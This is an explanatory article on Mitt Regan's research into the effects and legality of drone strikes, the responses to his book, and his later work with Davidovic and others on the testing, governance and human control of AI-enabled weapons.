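- **The law of armed conflict, at the state's choice.** Geoffrey Corn, an expert on military law, argues that this law should generally apply whenever a state needs military force against a transnational terrorist group. Critics could reply that states would then be granting themselves the more permissive rules.
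- **A very short armed conflict.** A state could say that the strike itself begins and ends one. Lawyers conventionally accept that idea only for conflicts between states.

Regan does not choose among them, and asks lawyers to resume a discussion that had lapsed about a dozen years earlier. Strikes meant to stop a group from ever becoming a threat raise a further problem, because preventive force has much less support in international law than force against an imminent attack.

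Here Regan doubts a government's claim that an armed conflict exists, whereas in his later essay on Chechnya he wanted courts to recognise armed conflicts that governments deny. These positions are consistent because in both he wants the facts of the fighting to decide which law applies.

### Replies and reviews

In 2023 the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy* published an article by Regan on his findings, with five responses, two of them about the purpose of the strikes. Sterman, an analyst at New America, calls the book an "excellent meta-analysis" but thinks it passes too quickly over the stated American aim of destroying Al Qaeda. He defines an endless war as one in which a state pursues goals it cannot achieve but is in no danger of defeat. Regan had assumed more modest goals, and ranked them from preventing attacks in the United States down to preventing attacks by affiliates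 in their own countries. Sterman objects that the government never clearly adopted such limits. It speaks of "degrading" a group without saying how far, so strikes can keep succeeding without ending the war. Killing leaders may even make peace harder, because the survivors may be unable to negotiate a settlement or enforce it.

Regan reconstructed the ranking himself. His findings on each goal do not depend on it, but they cannot show whether the campaign as a whole was worth fighting.

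Zimmerman, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, agrees that drones can weaken terrorist groups but will not defeat them. She regards a policy of managing the threat as a problem for the future, while Regan sees much merit in it. Regan accepts that lasting success may require better local government and economic opportunity, but he found little rigorous research on whether programmes to improve them work, so there is less evidence for going beyond managing the threat than there is for strikes.

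Laura Dickinson, a law professor at George Washington University, is more concerned about presidential power. In August 2021 President Biden declared the war in Afghanistan over. Two months later, in a case about a Guantánamo detainee, his administration's lawyers told a court that hostilities with Al Qaeda continued, including in Afghanistan. In *Over-the-Horizon Drone Strikes in an Ongoing Global War* (2023), Dickinson argues that drones make it possible to hold both positions, since the United States can keep striking a country without troops there. She argues that drones also weaken Congress. Justice Department opinions hold that a sufficiently limited operation is not a "war" that Congress must authorise, and an operation that puts few Americans at risk is easier to call limited. Dickinson presents her call for a different legal framework as going beyond Regan's book, but on international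 law he had already moved in that direction in his July 2022 article.

Blank, who directs a clinic on the law of armed conflict at Emory University, suggests that targeted killing has been very effective in giving the United States the freedom to pursue groups from Afghanistan to Somalia, when the public would probably not have supported ground wars in all those places. But this freedom depends on people at home and abroad accepting the strikes as legitimate. In 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death". Blank thinks the claim backfired because it encouraged others to look for victims and made the government seem to be hiding something.

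Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, has tried to measure legitimacy with survey experiments in France and the United States. French respondents preferred drones that support troops in battle under international oversight. Americans preferred strikes on terrorists in places where no troops are deployed, under their own government's rules, but moved towards international oversight when they expected civilian casualties. He leaves open how many deaths it takes to change people's minds. He also leaves open how people in the targeted countries judge the strikes, which matters more for Regan's subject and can't be learned from surveys in France and the United States.

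Ken Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, reviewed the book for the Lieber Institute in *Mitt Regan's Drone Strike* (2023). He was struck by how little law it contains, but recommended it to the people setting up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had announced in August 2022 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. Watkin doubted that attackers can meet their duty of precaution without an objective way to measure the harm they cause.

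Watkin gives an example from Regan's evidence on resentment. Senior officers in Afghanistan consistently said that civilian deaths helped the Taliban recruit. The research Regan reviews does not fully support this, but it shows that residents became less willing to give information and to cooperate in other ways. Watkin argues that in a war that depends on local informants, their cooperation is itself a military advantage. A commander may therefore have a legal reason to hold back even before weighing the expected civilian deaths.

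## Writing and advising on military AI since 2022

Regan began working on AI with Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa. In August 2022, a month after his article on drones and armed conflict, they submitted a paper to the journal *Frontiers in Big Data*, which published it in May 2023 as *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*. Regan took the lead on relations between states and Davidovic on testing, and each edited the other's section. They also wrote a longer, undated report, *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, for the Stockdale Center and BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms.

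By an "AI-enabled weapon" they mean one that uses AI somewhere in the targeting process, the series of steps by which a military chooses and attacks a target. The AI may only advise a human. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state may keep an army, because it protects people from violent attacks on their basic rights. Since other states are exploring AI-enabled weapons, it may develop them too.
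2. The way a state prepares for war is open to moral judgement. This is the subject of *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war. A state must prepare in ways that minimise the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting a war unjustly.
3. AI-enabled weapons add to both risks.
4. Rigorous testing before deployment reduces the risks, so a state has a duty to do it.
5. Even a state that tests carefully can frighten rivals into deploying weapons they have not tested. It must therefore develop its own weapons in ways that make this less likely.

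A pacifist would reject the first step, which Regan and Davidovic take from the philosopher Cécile Fabre and defend only briefly. But someone who thinks states should not build these weapons could still accept the two duties as the least states owe if they build them anyway.

The third step depends mainly on two features of AI, brittleness and opacity. A brittle system works only in the circumstances it was trained for, and its operators may not notice when it is operating outside them. An opaque system cannot explain its output in terms a person understands. In a crisis, a rival may not know whether a machine's action was intended and may assume the worst. In battle, a small mistake could spread faster than people can intervene.

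### What testing involves

The military calls the process TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the user's purpose.

Davidovic and Regan mention an object-recognition program that passes its output to a second program, which combines it with other information and offers a commander several courses of action. Suppose the first program learned to spot rocket launchers from images of green farmland, and the army moves to a desert where farmers carry irrigation pipes on flatbed trucks. The program may label a truck as a launcher, without any on-screen warning that conditions have changed. The second program treats the label as correct and ranks a strike first. The commander sees the ranking but not the reasons for it. The first program could have passed verification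 by finding 95 per cent of the launchers in its test images, but proper validation would have shown that farmland images were the wrong test for a desert.

The report recommends testing the programs together as well as separately, and with users who have different kinds of training. It calls for "modular" TEVV, with clear rules about which new tests each change requires. The move to the desert would require retesting the recognition program and anything that depends on it, but perhaps not the whole weapon. Testers should also define the operating envelope, the conditions in which the system behaves as expected, and ask whether a human would do the job better. In "shadow testing", the system records what it would do in the field but cannot act. Commanders can then introduce it gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, much as hospitals give trainee doctors more freedom as they gain experience.

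Regan and Davidovic want calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as far as its performance in a given setting justifies. They also want the kind of trust that Heather Roff and David Danks describe, the confidence we have in people whose values we know, and hope to create it by building legal and ethical requirements into the tests. But a test of whether a weapon spares civilians predicts its behaviour only in conditions like those of the test. We trust people with good values because we expect them to act well in situations nobody foresaw, and testing cannot provide that assurance about a weapon.

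Regan and Davidovic accept that the number of possible situations is immense and that testing will therefore miss some failures, so they want systems to fail "gracefully", without causing harm. They don't say how much testing is enough. Even in familiar conditions, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

### The security dilemma

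A security dilemma arises when one state's military preparations make others feel less safe, so they arm in turn, even if they all want only to defend themselves. It is most likely when attackers seem to have the advantage and when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The 2023 paper argues that AI makes both conditions more likely. Two weapons that look identical can run very different software, and whatever a state learns about a rival's software soon goes out of date. The prospect of fighting at machine speed also makes striking first tempting.

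Regan and Davidovic therefore ask states not to boast of a decisive advantage or talk about an "AI arms race". They also recommend confidence-building measures, the Cold War practice of exchanging information to reduce suspicion. A state could commit publicly to testing, and rivals would have some reason to believe the commitment because testing takes time and money. It could publish its testing procedures without the technical details, or let outsiders watch a system operate without seeing its code. States could also agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

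The report describes the weaknesses of these measures. Such agreements are often vague and lack any means of verification. Cold War rivals, by contrast, could observe many of each other's weapons from the air, and they knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what they were trying to avoid. Sharing safety advice could also help an enemy field a working weapon.

### What has changed since 2023

The paper describes AI as it was in 2022 and early 2023, and AI models have become far more capable since. Some newer systems raise their own testing problems. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in February 2026, calls generative AI and AI agents "highly unsuitable" for weapons. One reason it gives is that they reason poorly, which is less convincing now than it was at publication. The other is that they can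 respond differently to the same situation, which remains a problem for anyone who has to certify a weapon. Like Regan and Davidovic, it recommends rigorous testing rather than a ban.

States also have more experience with AI in war. The 2023 paper warned that simulated data would not be good enough for high-risk weapons. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that the targeting models in Delta, the country's command system, were being trained on real battlefield data. This gives Ukraine better data for its own war, but a model trained on that data would still need new tests before anyone used it elsewhere.

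### Decision support and the human at the last step

By 2025 Regan thought the international debate on military AI was focused on the wrong systems. In *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), an article for the Lieber Institute, he writes that the debate has dealt overwhelmingly with lethal autonomous weapon systems. States have not agreed on a definition, but many use the term for weapons that identify and strike targets without human intervention. Israel's use of AI in Gaza, the most controversial military use of the technology, does not fit that description because Israeli programs generate lists of people and buildings as potential targets and humans decide whether to strike them.

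Regan argues that this "decision support" can be dangerous too. Some observers say that orders to strike as many targets as possible, as fast as possible, left Israeli personnel less able to consider other information. Earlier choices also affect who dies, such as which features mark a person as a Hamas militant, what confidence level the program must reach, and what data it uses to estimate how many people are in a building.

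American policy has a similar gap. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, describes three programs from a 2020 demonstration. TITAN compiles data from many sources, Prometheus uses it to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches targets with weapons. None is a weapon system, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover them.

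Regan instead proposes treating the people, organisations and machines involved as one sociotechnical system, because they produce the result together. Designers would consult commanders, operators and people the system might harm, as well as engineers. The military would keep checking the system after deployment, because conditions change and operators may start using a tool for jobs it was not built for. Explanations would differ by role, since a software engineer and a commander need to know different things.

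This approach also explains why Regan thinks a human at the last step is not enough. *Professor Mitt Regan*, a page on the legal education site TalksOnLaw, quotes him calling automation bias "a serious risk to the ethical and lawful use of force". Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output without judging it critically. The person who approves a strike may also know the situation only through information that several programs have filtered. According to *Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of a talk by Regan, he wants human judgement at every stage of targeting, because people can assess context and intent in ways that AI cannot.

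His main historical example involves a different kind of error. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly showed that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members, in the middle of a firefight, reported that it was descending and sending a military one. The display gave the altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to work out the rate themselves. A systems engineer had suggested displaying it, but the designers did not do so. The case supports Regan's view that a design decision can contribute to a mistake years later. It also shows that people under stress can misread correct information from a machine, so more human judgement does not always make a system safer.

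A system view spreads responsibility among many people. Regan presents this as one answer to the worry that nobody will be accountable when an AI-enabled weapon kills the wrong person. Spreading responsibility could also make the problem worse, if designers, testers and commanders can each blame someone else. To prevent that, a military would have to assign specific duties in advance, and the article does not say how.

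### The paradox of precision

Regan's drone research had treated precision as partly a matter of procedure. In the talk he describes a "paradox of precision", in which confidence in AI's accuracy leads a military to carry out more strikes and cause more civilian harm overall. For example, if a tool halves the average number of civilian deaths per strike from 1 to 0.5, but an army then carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, total civilian deaths rise from 100 to 150.

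Reports from Gaza suggest that this can happen even if nobody overestimates the AI. According to press accounts that DiNapoli cites, Israel often ran out of good targets in earlier wars, but with AI it could produce new targets faster than it attacked them. Removing that shortage could by itself increase the number of strikes. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many strikes and deaths there would have been without the AI.

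### Advisory roles and the Oslo project

Regan advises several organisations that work on military AI, though most of his own contribution is not public. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists him as a member of an expert group advising DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the law and ethics of military AI. His author page at Just Security says the group is run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government. Neither biography mentions any publications by the group.

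He also advises the NATO Innovation Fund on NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which require lawful use, clear human responsibility and testing throughout a system's life. The fund invests in start-ups whose technology has civilian and military uses. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) commits it to assessing companies against the principles before investing and to reviewing them every year. The strategy excludes makers of cluster bombs and chemical weapons, among others, but does not specifically exclude makers of autonomous weapons. The fund says it consults outside experts but does not name them.

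Georgetown Law lists Regan on the international advisory board of the Responsible by Design Institute, which promotes responsible design and governance of new military technologies. The institute's name resembles the title of *Responsible by Design*, a 2025 report by GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI, but Georgetown Law does not connect Regan with the commission. Like Regan, the report argues for considering a system's whole life and the institutions around it.

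The Oslo project runs from January 2025 to June 2028 with money from the Research Council of Norway. Davidovic and Greg Reichberg lead it, according to PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*. Georgetown Law and Just Security name Regan as a participant but don't describe his role. The researchers are consulting people in industry, the military and government to map how AI-enabled weapons are developed and used. They plan to produce risk assessment tools for companies, investors and military buyers. Georgetown Law's Center on National Security, a partner in the project, divides the work between the system that delivers a weapon to the military and the targeting process that uses it.

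PRIO (2025) summarises one early publication, a comment by Davidovic in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as arguing that calls for "meaningful human control" are too vague to guide policy unless they specify why humans should be involved, what kind of involvement is needed and what exactly the policy governs. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the military debate, makes a similar criticism of the word "AI" and cites a 2025 work by Davidovic as an example of imprecise use. The term "AI-enabled weapon" is also somewhat open to this criticism because it covers both a fixed image-recognition program and a system that keeps learning in the field, which need very different tests.

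### Human control

Meaningful human control still has many supporters. Forty-two states called for it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. DiNapoli also defends it, but in a form close to Regan's position. He rejects the phrase "human in the loop" because whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the task. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving, but only supervising it if the task is keeping a safe distance. For DiNapoli, control is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape a system's outcomes, and much of that can happen well before an attack.

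Supporters disagree about whether someone must be able to stop an attack once it has begun. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign on the issue, says yes. DiNapoli thinks this requirement is too strict and doesn't match what states do, since at least 30 already use defensive systems with some autonomy.

Regan gives good reasons why a human at the last step is not enough, but he has not clearly said when one is necessary. The 2023 paper expects some systems to operate without supervision and recommends that states share advice on setting limits and shutting systems down safely. In his talk, however, Regan calls for human judgement at every stage, which suggests that the last stage needs it too. The difference matters if, for example, a soldier surrenders after a weapon has been launched. Careful design will not save him unless the weapon can recognise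 surrender or someone can call it off.

### Testing under pressure

A state is least likely to test thoroughly when it fears falling behind, which is also when the duty to test matters most. It still has selfish reasons to test, since an unreliable weapon can kill its own troops. It can also deploy a weapon gradually, using some functions while it tests the rest.

The 2023 paper cited the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as the kind of public commitment that might reassure rivals. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that military AI projects do not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). These lapses give rivals less reason to trust the Pentagon's commitments.

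American officials have also ignored the advice about language. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon followed in January 2026 with a plan to speed up its use of AI. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. These policies don't rule out careful testing, but they put testers under pressure and give other states a reason to hurry.

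Whether Regan and Davidovic's remedies can work depends on why states skip tests. If states skip them only because they expect rivals to do the same, they are in an Assurance Game like the one Regan and Rohrer found in law firms, and better information could help. If a state gains by skipping tests whatever its rivals do, it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance will not be enough. Regan and Davidovic mostly assume the first situation, but a state cannot easily check how well a rival has tested its software, so even states that would prefer to test may not trust each other to. States will probably accept tests that protect their own forces more readily than tests that mainly protect foreign civilians.
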